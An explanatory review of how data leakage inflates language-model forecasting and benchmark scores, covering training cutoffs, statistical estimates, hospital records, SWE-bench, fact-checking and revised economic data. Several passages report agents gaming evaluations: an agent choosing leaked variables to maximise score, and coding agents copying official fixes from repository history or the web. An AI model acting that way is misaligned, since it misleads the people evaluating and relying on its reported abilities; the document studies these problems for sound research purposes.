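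Several such models exist. Sarkar and Vafa mention one trained on texts up to 1914 and another on English texts from 1450 to 1950. He, Lv and colleagues built a series of models, each trained on text up to a particular year. Gao and colleagues cite DatedGPT, which Yan and Gao helped develop, and a 4-billion-parameter model that Kelly, Malamud and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens of text in date order.

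Otherwise identical models with different training cutoffs could show how much later data improves a backtest. Researchers could give each model the same headlines and compare how well it trades on them. A model trained on later data should do better if it has memorized outcomes, although it might also do better because it has learned more about how markets work.

But this comparison would measure the effect only for models of that size and design. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, date-limited models are several orders of magnitude smaller than current language models and therefore less capable. If a small model trained up to 2015 forecasts the events of 2016 badly and one of the most capable current models forecasts them well, the larger model may be reproducing outcomes from its training data, or it may be better at forecasting.

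Building a date-limited model of the same quality would be difficult. Merchant and Levy point out that training a frontier model only for backtests would probably cost too much. There may also be too little text from before an early cutoff, since current models learn from trillions of tokens, many of them collected only recently. For a frontier model, the safest choice therefore remains a forecast date after its release.

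## How much of a backtest score is leakage rather than skill?

When researchers can't restrict a test to questions from after a model's release, they need to know how much of the score comes from remembered outcomes. Zhang and Stadie studied this for models that answer without searching. They found that the usual check can't measure this share, and they developed two ways to estimate it under certain assumptions.

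### The before-and-after check

Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. They take clearly better scores on the earlier questions as a sign that the model memorized outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie tried the check where it should find nothing. They collected 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench's archive, each with a crowd forecast from before the outcome. For each of five leading models, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They scored the models like this:

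advantage = Brier score of the crowd − Brier score of the model

They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared the average advantage. It was 0.044 to 0.061 higher in the earlier half for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. All four differences were statistically significant, so the check would have flagged these models as having memorized outcomes that came after their training data ended.

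The likely cause is that a model's training data legitimately contains more information about times close to its cutoff. Suppose the data ends in December and the model has to predict a central bank's interest rate. For a January forecast, the data includes the current rate and the bank's latest statements. By July, there may have been several rate changes that are missing from the data, while the crowd has followed all of them. The model's advantage over the crowd therefore shrinks as the months pass, even if it has memorized no outcomes. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency.

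The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which was not significant. Its cutoff was in January 2026, so its questions covered only March to July. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those months, no gap was larger than 0.017, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The gap therefore depends heavily on the period the questions cover.

Zhang and Stadie also take this as support for the stated cutoffs, which Paleka and colleagues consider unreliable, but the support is weak. If GPT-5.5's training data had run to February 2026, the leaked questions would have been those from January and February, which the shorter period also leaves out. Testing each model only on questions from after its release would have settled the matter.

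### Why the scores cannot settle it

A model's score on older questions depends on its skill, on recency and on leakage. Zhang and Stadie write this as:

*m*(*g*) = *m*₀(*g*) − *L*(*g*)

Here *g* is the time from the training cutoff to the question's resolution, which is negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. The measured Brier score is *m*. The leakage-free score, *m*₀, is what the same model would have got from legitimate information alone, so it includes both skill and recency. *L* is the improvement from leakage.

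After the cutoff, *L* is zero and the measured score is the honest score. Before the cutoff, researchers can observe *m* but neither of the two quantities behind it. Suppose a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Honest score before the cutoff | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The model knew more about the earlier period | 0.15 | 0 |
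| The model remembered outcomes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The model remembered outcomes, and the earlier questions were harder | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the forecasts and outcomes alone can choose between such explanations. If *m̄* is the average measured score before the cutoff, the inflation *B* can have any value in this range:

0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m̄*

For the model in the example, leakage could have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. The upper end assumes that the score without leakage would have been 1, the worst possible. Testing the model on more questions would make the backtest score of 0.15 more precise but would not narrow this range.

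A score near 1 without leakage is implausible. But even if we assume that the model without leakage would do no worse than always answering 0.5, the range is still 0 to 0.10. That width is more than three times the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench.

The proof also means that similar scores before and after the cutoff are no evidence of a clean test. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, put 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions to six models without search. These are the Brier scores:

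| Model | Questions resolved by the end of 2024 | Questions resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |

The Claude models did slightly better on the newer questions, which is the opposite of what leakage should produce. Li and colleagues conclude that crossing the cutoff makes little difference overall. But the Qwen models improved by similar amounts, although their training data ended around October 2023, well before the newer questions. The newer questions were therefore probably easier, which could hide the effect of leakage on scores for the older ones. Three of the Claude models could also have learned the outcomes of some newer questions, since the paper lists their cutoffs as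 between July 2025 and January 2026.

The way researchers write the questions can also remove the drop in accuracy after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers that appeared over 26 months. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on questions from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. The team then blanked out terms in the abstracts of 400 of these papers and asked three models to fill them in. Accuracy on this task was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On an older collection of papers, accuracy on the same kind of fill-in-the-blank task fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

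To see why, Zhang and colleagues used 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a model with a public training set. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by a model.

The model had seen all 40 papers, so the absence of a drop does not show that its training data excluded them. It may still mean that leakage did not inflate the score. Zhang and Stadie suggest that rewriting a question makes the model's memory less useful, which would reduce any inflation.

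### What a partial memory is worth

A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

With *w* = 0, the model makes its honest forecast, and with *w* = 1, it gives the outcome. Subtracting the outcome from both sides shows that the leak reduces the error by the same fraction:

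forecast − outcome = (1 − *w*) × (honest forecast − outcome)

The Brier score squares this error. If *b*₀ is the honest Brier score on the question, the score with the leak is (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀, and the saving is:

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀ = *b*₀ × *w* × (2 − *w*)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens, so *b*₀ = 0.7² = 0.49:

| *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Saving | Share of the maximum saving |
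|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 0.0931 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 0.2499 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.3675 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.49 | 100% |

If a model's memory of an event moves its forecast halfway to the outcome, its Brier score improves by three quarters as much as it would if the model knew the outcome. For an event that happened, a forecast of 30% would rise to only 65%, which readers would not recognise as a memorised answer.

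How much leakage lowers the Brier score also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. If the model would have said 0.9 and the event happened, *b*₀ is 0.01, and perfect memory could lower the score by at most that much. On the question where the forecast without leakage was 0.3, the same memory lowers the score by 49 times as much. The share of questions that leaked is a poor guide to how much the overall score is inflated, because a few remembered surprises can improve it more than hundreds of remembered outcomes that were expected.

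The formula leaves out leaks that make a forecast worse. For example, a model might have memorised an early news report that turned out to be wrong, which would move its forecast away from the outcome. The formula also applies only to squared errors. In a coding test, a program either works or fails. If a model reproduces a memorised solution with probability *w* and would otherwise succeed with probability *p*₀, memorisation raises its chance of success by *w* × (1 − *p*₀), which is proportional to *w*.

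### Two ways to estimate the inflation

Estimating how much leakage inflates a score requires information from outside the backtest about how the model would have scored without leakage. Zhang and Stadie get this information from either the cutoff date or a second model.

The first estimate uses the cutoff and assumes that honest performance changes gradually. A model knows a little less about each successive month, but nothing about its legitimate knowledge should change suddenly on the day its training data ends. Remembered outcomes do stop there. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff therefore measures the leakage just before it:

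jump = error just after the cutoff − error just before the cutoff

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It can fail if the stated cutoff is wrong or if the mix of questions changes at the same time. The jump can also understate leakage. News about the last few weeks before a cutoff may not have reached the training data, so the model has less to remember. Some events just after the cutoff were practically decided before it, and the model can legitimately predict these well.

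The jump at the cutoff doesn't measure leakage from earlier years, which the training data may cover in far more text. To estimate that leakage, researchers would have to assume how performance without leakage changes over time and extend that curve backwards from after the cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on coding problems, the correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the curve and the period they used.

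The second estimate compares the model with another that cannot have learned the outcomes. Economists call it difference-in-differences:

inflation = (model's error after − before) − (clean model's error after − before)

Suppose a model's Brier score worsens by 0.06, from 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff to 0.20 on later ones, while a clean model's worsens from 0.17 to 0.20 on the same questions. The clean model's change of 0.03 reflects recency and the mix of questions. The remaining 0.03 of the first model's change is the estimated inflation, so its adjusted score on the older questions is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17.

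The clean model can be better or worse overall, because constant differences cancel out, but its scores must change over time as the tested model's would without leakage. This condition is hard to meet because a clean model usually has an earlier cutoff, so the same questions are further from its training data. A weak clean model may also have learned too little about current events for recency to help it much. Its scores then hardly change, and the calculation counts the tested model's gain from recency as leakage. If the clean model gains more from recency than the tested model does, the estimate is too low and can hide a leak.

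Models trained only on text up to a fixed date, described in the previous section, seem ideal for such comparisons. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used them in *Reading or Remembering?* to test what other models remember about the US economy. They asked whether growth, as first published, was above 2% in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024. They then measured how often a model rated a quarter with strong growth above one with weak growth. Random guessing would get half of these pairs right, a score of 0.50.

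A model trained on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which its training text could not have covered. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this score to general assumptions about dates and eras. Seven modern models scored 0.66 to 0.83 on the full set. Those scores look like weaker evidence of memory when compared with date-limited models, one of which reached 0.64, than when compared with a baseline of 0.50.

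Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than a series of date-limited models, which answered only about periods after their own training and scored 0.48. The modern models were mostly much larger, which could explain part of their lead. After correction for the seven comparisons, none did significantly better than a small model whose training data ran to the end of 2024.

### An experiment with planted leaks

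Nobody knows how much leakage inflates a commercial model's backtest score, so Zhang and Stadie created a case where they knew the amount. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a model with public parameters, on about 95 million tokens of text, most of it filler. The rest consisted of invented news articles and similar documents about ForecastBench questions that had resolved before April 2026, the artificial cutoff.

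Both copies of the model received documents about the same subjects, but only one copy's documents contained the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie used another model to check that it could answer each question from the version with the outcome and not from the version without it. They removed questions that the original model already answered correctly with confidence, which left 988. They then randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents.

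The inflation is the difference between the Brier scores of the two copies of the model. It was −0.003 for questions without documents, which is effectively zero. It rose to about 0.01 with one copy of a document, about 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with 64. Events that make the news usually appear in far more than one article, so a commercial model's training data could easily include an outcome dozens of times. But the figures come from one model and a short period of extra training, and the same number of articles may have a different effect among the trillions of tokens in ordinary training.

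Researchers on the Hubble project trained language models from scratch with and without the questions and answers of four standard tests. In Zhang and Stadie's analysis, including one copy in the training data raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 and 256 copies by 40. The tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, not forecasting.

The planted leaks also allowed a test of the formula. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions by how badly the copy without outcomes had done, and estimated *w* from how far the other copy's forecasts had moved. For questions with 64 copies, this gave:

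| Questions | Inflation predicted by the formula | Measured inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Middle third | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| Hardest third | 0.185 | 0.112 |

As predicted, the inflation was much larger on hard questions. But the formula overestimated it there, because it used the same *w* for all questions and the model used less of what it had read about the hardest ones. Solving the formula for each third separately gives a *w* of about 0.55 for the easiest third, 0.44 for the middle and 0.18 for the hardest. When the questions were sorted by the crowd's uncertainty instead, which does not depend on the outcome, the overestimate for the hardest third was even larger (0.127, compared with a measured 0.053).

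Zhang and Stadie then looked for the leak as an outsider would, by measuring the jump at the artificial cutoff. The jump was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. They found no jump at a date four months earlier, where there should be none.

The method detected the leak but overestimated its size. The true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model learned to favour "no" on all questions, including those it had read nothing about. This bias had almost no effect on its score before the cutoff, where most answers were "no" anyway. After the cutoff, 35.5% were "yes", and the bias worsened its Brier score by 0.028. A jump can therefore combine better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it, so researchers cannot simply subtract the jump from a model's result.

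The simple before-and-after check would also have given the right answer here, with a gap of 0.053 for the copy with the outcomes and 0.001 for the other. The experiment confirms that a real leak widens this gap, but it does not reproduce the false alarms that recency seems to cause in commercial models.

### Results for released models

Zhang and Stadie compared five models with GPT-5, whose training data ends in September 2024. They used 265 questions that resolved in the first half of 2025 and 1,207 that resolved later, up to July 2026. The simple gap is the before-and-after check, and the adjusted gap subtracts the change in GPT-5's scores:

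| Model | Simple gap | Adjusted gap | Smallest effect the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |

All five models did better on the earlier questions, but none had a significant positive gap after the adjustment. GPT-5 had a gap of about 0.04 between the two columns, even though all the questions resolved after its stated cutoff.

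The results for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were significantly negative, which a leak that helped the models could not cause. GPT-5 may have benefited more from recency than they did, in which case the adjustment was too large and could have hidden small leaks. Zhang and Stadie chose GPT-5 before they saw the results, because its forecasts resembled Qwen3.5's on questions whose answers could not have been available to any model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5, the five estimates were between −0.004 and 0.050, and again none was significant.

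Comparing Qwen3.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ends in 2021, raised the adjusted gap from 0.020 to 0.055. That result was not significant either, but it shows how choosing an outdated model for comparison can make a newer model's advantage look like leakage.

GPT-5.5 did show a jump at its cutoff. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted while questions were open, so these cannot contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie later asked GPT-5.5 the same questions and compared its answers with the live forecasts of two older models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's lead over them was 0.078 larger (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) for questions that resolved in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than for those that resolved in the 90 days after it.

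The jump remained significant with windows of 60 and 120 days. Moving the assumed cutoff one or two months later reduced the jump by about as much as expected if the real cutoff was at the start of December. This also makes GPT-5.5's stated cutoff somewhat less doubtful.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the method produced jumps of up to 0.048 even at dates when no model's training data ended. The sample is also small, with only 60 questions from before the cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie instead compared GPT-5.5 with retrospective forecasts from MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. Those two models have cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorized many of the same outcomes, which would make GPT-5.5's lead look smaller. GPT-5.5 most likely memorized some outcomes from late 2025, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

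The same comparison with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at their own cutoffs.

Zhang and Stadie checked that the method can find leakage in released models by applying it to LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 dated problems from programming contests. Earlier work had found signs that models knew some of the solutions. After an adjustment for later problems being harder, the share of problems solved dropped by 9.0 percentage points at GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff and by 9.5 points at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at the other's cutoff or at the four other dates tested.

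GPT-4o's result held up when Zhang and Stadie compared problems of equal difficulty, but Claude's became only marginally significant. Four newer models with 2024 cutoffs did not show the same pattern. GPT-5 had an 11.9-point jump in the wrong direction, because the comparison models improved more on the later problems than it did. The method's assumption clearly failed for GPT-5, and such a failure could be harder to notice on forecasting questions.

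### What a null result leaves open

A model can have leakage even when its test result is not significant. The smallest effect that the tests would detect at least 80% of the time ranged from 0.046 to 0.098 for the five models compared with GPT-5, and from 0.053 to 0.111 for the four models tested at their own cutoffs. Any of these tests would often have missed the planted leak with 16 copies, which had an effect of about 0.04.

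Small samples are an even greater problem in economics. Arunkumar and colleagues had models read statements and minutes from the US central bank, then used the models' assessments to predict the current quarter's economic growth. They compared models that could have remembered the outcomes with models trained only on earlier text. The possible effect of memory ranged from a 0.9% increase in forecast error to a 3.4% reduction. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect a reduction smaller than 8.8%. Leaving out just 2021 turned every apparent reduction into an increase.

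Both of Zhang and Stadie's estimates can also miss a large leak if it affects questions on both sides of the dividing date equally. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model could have learned outcomes from both before and after July 2025, where Zhang and Stadie divided the questions. If it remembered both groups equally well, the difference between them would be zero. Misleading memories could also cancel out helpful ones.

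The same limitation rules out these estimates for agents that search the web. A search can reveal the outcome of a question from after the training cutoff as easily as one from before it, so leaked pages may raise scores on both sides without causing a jump at the cutoff. Researchers could run the agent's model without search to look for leakage from training, but the result may not carry over to the full agent. A model given good articles may rely less on what it memorized in training, or the articles may help it recall what happened next.

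## Does the same problem arise in medical, software, fact-checking and economic records?

Researchers also test language models on hospital records, code repositories, fact-checked claims and economic data, and in all four a later entry can give away the answer. Not all of these tests ask for a forecast. An agent that has to fix an old bug predicts nothing, but its score means little if it can copy the finished fix. The filter also needs a different date for each kind of record:

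| Record | What the model must work out | Later entry that gives it away | What the filter should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital record | Diagnosis, death or discharge | Discharge summary, billing codes | When the entry became readable in the system |
| Code repository | How to fix a bug | The developers' own fix | Whether the change came after the starting version |
| Fact-checked claim | Whether the claim is true | The fact-check article, later reporting | When the evidence appeared, compared with the date of the claim |
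| Economic or company data | Growth, prices or earnings | A revised figure | When that version of the figure came out |

### Hospital records

Most of the evidence comes from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Many of its entries have two timestamps. The chart time is when an event, such as a scan or a blood test, happened. The store time is when the result became readable in the record. If a patient has a scan at 2 p.m. and the report arrives at 5 p.m., a doctor making a decision at 3 p.m. cannot read the report. The filter should therefore use the store time.

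*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) gives an extreme example of leakage in medical records. One test question asked whether a patient would die in hospital, based on what was known at 16:18. The patient died at 21:56, and the discharge summary recording the death entered the system at 08:19 the next morning. But the summary had a chart time of midnight, so a filter based on chart time let it through, and the model could read about a death that happened more than five hours after the cutoff.

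*EarlyDx* (2026) compared the two timestamps in a test where models list a patient's diagnoses at the time of admission from the emergency department. Filtering by store time removed 2.7% of laboratory results and 19.3% of radiology reports. The main model's F1 score, which combines the share of its diagnoses that are correct with the share of correct diagnoses it finds, fell modestly from 0.546 to 0.512. It remained well above the 0.385 scored by the best model without special training.

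Billing codes are a worse problem because they have no usable timestamp. Hospitals finalise these standardised diagnosis codes only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, used only these codes to predict deaths in hospital across 422,534 admissions. They trained three conventional statistical models, not language models. All three reached an AUROC of about 0.97, which means they gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived in about 97% of such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

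The database's documentation warns against using the codes this way, but Ramadan and colleagues found them in 37 of 92 much-cited studies that predicted an outcome of the same hospital stay. This count does not show how much the codes inflated the 37 studies' scores, since the studies could also use other data, and doctors would have known about some of the coded conditions, such as diabetes, from the start. But researchers cannot easily separate these conditions from the rest, because even the flag that marks a condition as present on admission is added afterwards by coders.

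### Medical histories written in hindsight

A description of a patient's condition on arrival can leak the diagnosis even if everything in it was true at the time. Tests of diagnostic agents often take such descriptions from the discharge summary, whose author already knew the diagnosis when choosing which symptoms to mention.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four open-weight models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. The models had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

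| Description of the patient | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Record made on arrival, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary written by a language model, as in existing tests | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The summaries in the second row had already passed a check meant to catch any that named the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis terms from all the descriptions, scores fell by 3 to 5 points but the gaps stayed the same. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena", the medical term for black stools, which suggests bleeding in the gut. The gaps also appeared in a second group of patients, at 11.1 and 18.1 points.

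These gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because a doctor who questions a patient on arrival learns much that the arrival record leaves out. MIMIC-IV has no notes from that conversation, so nobody can tell how many of the extra details the patient reported on arrival and how many the author selected later. The leak raised the scores of six interactive agents but barely changed their ranking, so it may distort comparisons between agents less than claims about how well they diagnose.

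Designers of these tests have worried more about another leak. When an agent orders an examination that the patient never had, a second model generates the result, often with access to the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that giving five such models the diagnosis had a negligible effect, changing how clearly their laboratory results pointed to it by at most 1.4 percentage points.

### Notes that contain the plan

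Hospital staff often write down what they expect to happen. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. Even with a date filter, the model relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Notes from the day of surgery often contained phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow".

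A note stating the doctors' plan is legitimate evidence if it was in the record at the time of the prediction, just as a central bank's guidance is in an economic forecast. But a prediction that only repeats the plan gives the doctors no new information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) makes the same distinction for unplanned tests and consultations, which may show that a doctor is already worried. It recommends freezing the record as staff could see it at the time of the prediction, which removes leakage, and separately testing how well the model predicts before doctors have recognised the problem.

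The date filter that Cho and colleagues describe may have created a real leak, however. It kept notes from the day before discharge for patients who went home the day after surgery, but removed them for patients who stayed longer. A note saying "home tomorrow" could therefore remain only in the records of patients who left early. As with the forecast dates for the Starship question, the cutoff must not depend on the outcome.

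Masking the discharge words in the training notes made the model's probabilities more cautious and better calibrated, but did not consistently improve the model's ability to tell the two groups apart. The masking also could not separate leaks from legitimate plans.

AI agents that build prediction models can introduce leaks themselves. According to *LeakBench* (2026), an agent told to maximise its score tends to pick variables recorded after the prediction time. When a checking program flagged those variables, the agent removed them and passed all the checks.

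### Code repositories

SWE-bench is a widely used coding test based on real bugs in public software. An agent receives a project's code as it was before the developers fixed a bug, and automated tests check whether the agent's own fix works. Developers save their work as a series of changes called commits, each linked to the one before. The commit the agent starts from serves as the forecast date, so the agent should see only that commit and its predecessors.

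In 2025, researchers reported that some SWE-bench test environments still contained later commits, including the official fixes, so an agent could find the solution in the project's history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that this differs from a leak through training because the model does not need to remember anything. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history, with further clean-up in early 2026.

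The repair missed some copies. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the software it used to build its environments removed later commits from Python projects but not from those in other languages, where it cut the link to the online repository but left the later commits on the local disk. *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing these commits, and none scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model ran once per condition, so a two-point change, or six tasks, could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why none of the eight improved.

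Later commits are also only part of the problem, because the fixes are public on the web. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. A language model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the local history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access:

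| Model | Tasks solved, standard test | Tasks solved, history and web blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Newer models seem to be better at finding existing fixes, so the same flaw can distort comparisons between model generations.

The audit concluded that Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful solutions, which covers about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when both routes were closed. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer, so the leaks inflated its score by much less than 55 points. A small part of the drop may have occurred because blocking the web also removes legitimate documentation. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own test built from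 private code, but its own model's score fell the most.

Installed software can also leak later information. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The test environment had a version of jq newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear, and the agent concluded that someone had already fixed it. Jain reports that this pushed the agent towards searching for the fix. To avoid this leak, the environment needs old versions of its tools as well as an old version of the code.

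### Fact-checked claims

In a fact-checking test, a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the claim is true. The forecast date is the day someone made the claim, since a fact-checker has only what is available by then. The most obvious leak is the professional fact-checkers' published verdict, along with any page that repeats it.

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) counts evidence as leaked if it relies on the fact-check or contains information that was unknown when the claim appeared. Evidence published after the claim can still count as clean. For a claim from 2 March 2016 about a Coca-Cola campaign, an article from 30 March counted as clean because it covered the same incident without mentioning the claim or the fact-check. A chronological filter would exclude that article. Excluding it is stricter than necessary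 for testing whether a model can reason from evidence, but correct for testing what the model could have concluded on 2 March.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the effect of later evidence on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web. The collection dates each claim but not its evidence, so they recovered publication dates from the pages. They found a reliable date for only 40% of the 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 18.8% of those dated pieces were newer than the claim. Another 40% had only a capture date, and they kept those pages only if the capture date was no later than the claim's date.

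They then asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,513 claims, once with only the evidence they could date to before the claim and once with all of it:

| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With some datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| With none | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

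For more than half of the claims, one condition had evidence and the other had none. Much of the missing evidence may have been old, undated pages, so the 9.0 points combine the effects of hindsight and over-blocking. Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points in the first row as the most that hindsight could explain among claims with evidence in both conditions. However, they had already removed pages from fact-checking sites, the most direct source of leakage, so neither figure includes the effect of those pages.

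On a second collection, QuanTemp++, allowing evidence newer than the claim made no measurable difference. Only 4.1% of the evidence was newer, and for 70% of claims the model received the same five pieces whether or not newer evidence was allowed. The size of the leak therefore depends on how the collection was built, so a result from one collection cannot be applied to another.

Qwen3-14B also seemed to have memorised some of the claims. Given no evidence, it classified 42% of the true claims as true, but only 13% after software had replaced names, places and dates with labels. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because it also classified more of the false claims as false, and these made up two thirds of the set. GPT-2 XL, trained on text up to 2017, instead classified more of the true claims as true after the replacement.

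Lu and Setiawan attribute most of Qwen's drop to the loss of memorized information, but the masking also made some claims impossible to judge. For example, the software mistook COVID-19 for a person, so "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. GPT-2 XL is also much weaker than Qwen, so its different result is an imperfect control.

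### Revised economic figures

Economic data can leak even if the model sees only figures for periods before the forecast date, because statistical offices keep revising them. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) counted an average of 10.3 revisions for each US GDP figure and 12.9 for each payroll figure. A file downloaded today usually contains only the latest version.

Companies also correct their accounts. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. Enron drastically restated its earnings for several years, and many databases no longer have the original figures. A backtest that uses the corrected figures gives the model evidence of a problem that investors could not see in the figures available at the time.

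The remedy is a point-in-time database, which keeps every version of a figure with the date it came out. Economists call each dated version of the data a vintage. Suppose a database contains these invented growth figures:

| Quarter | Growth | Published on |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 15 May |
| First, revised | 0.4% | 30 September |
| Second | 0.8% | 14 August |
| Second, revised | 0.9% | 20 December |

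For a forecast on 1 September, the database excludes everything published after that date and returns the latest remaining growth figure for each of the two quarters, 1.0% and 0.8%. An ordinary file from the following year would give 0.4% and 0.9%. Growth was slowing in the data available to the forecaster, but it speeds up in the later file.

Such databases exist for many official statistics. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs one called ALFRED, and the Philadelphia Fed maintains another. Even within the right vintage, some figures are more reliable than others. *Forecasting* (2020) points out that the newest figure in any vintage is a first estimate, while older ones have already been revised several times.

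The researcher must also decide which version of the outcome the model has to predict. Depending on that choice, a leak can even raise the model's error instead of lowering it. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data, in which errors in the first estimates tend to persist from one month to the next. When a simple forecasting model received revised history, its average error in predicting first estimates rose from 0.979 to 1.173, because the revisions had removed past errors that would have helped the model predict the next one. The result does not show how often real revisions have this effect.

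### When the model remembers the revision

A point-in-time database controls only the figures a model receives, not those it learned in training. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for US GDP growth in each quarter, once as first published and once after all revisions. They then calculated which mixture of the two official figures came closest to the model's answers for 1980 to 2019:

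| What the model had to recall | Weight of first published figure | Weight of revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| First published figure | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Revised figure | 0.41 | 0.59 |

If a quarter's growth was first published as 2% and later revised to 3%, this mixture would give about 2.3% for the first figure and 2.6% for the revised one. The model's answers also contained large errors of other kinds, so the weights describe a tendency, not individual answers. But a model with this tendency cannot reliably stand in for a forecaster working at the time, because some of its "first" figures already include later corrections.

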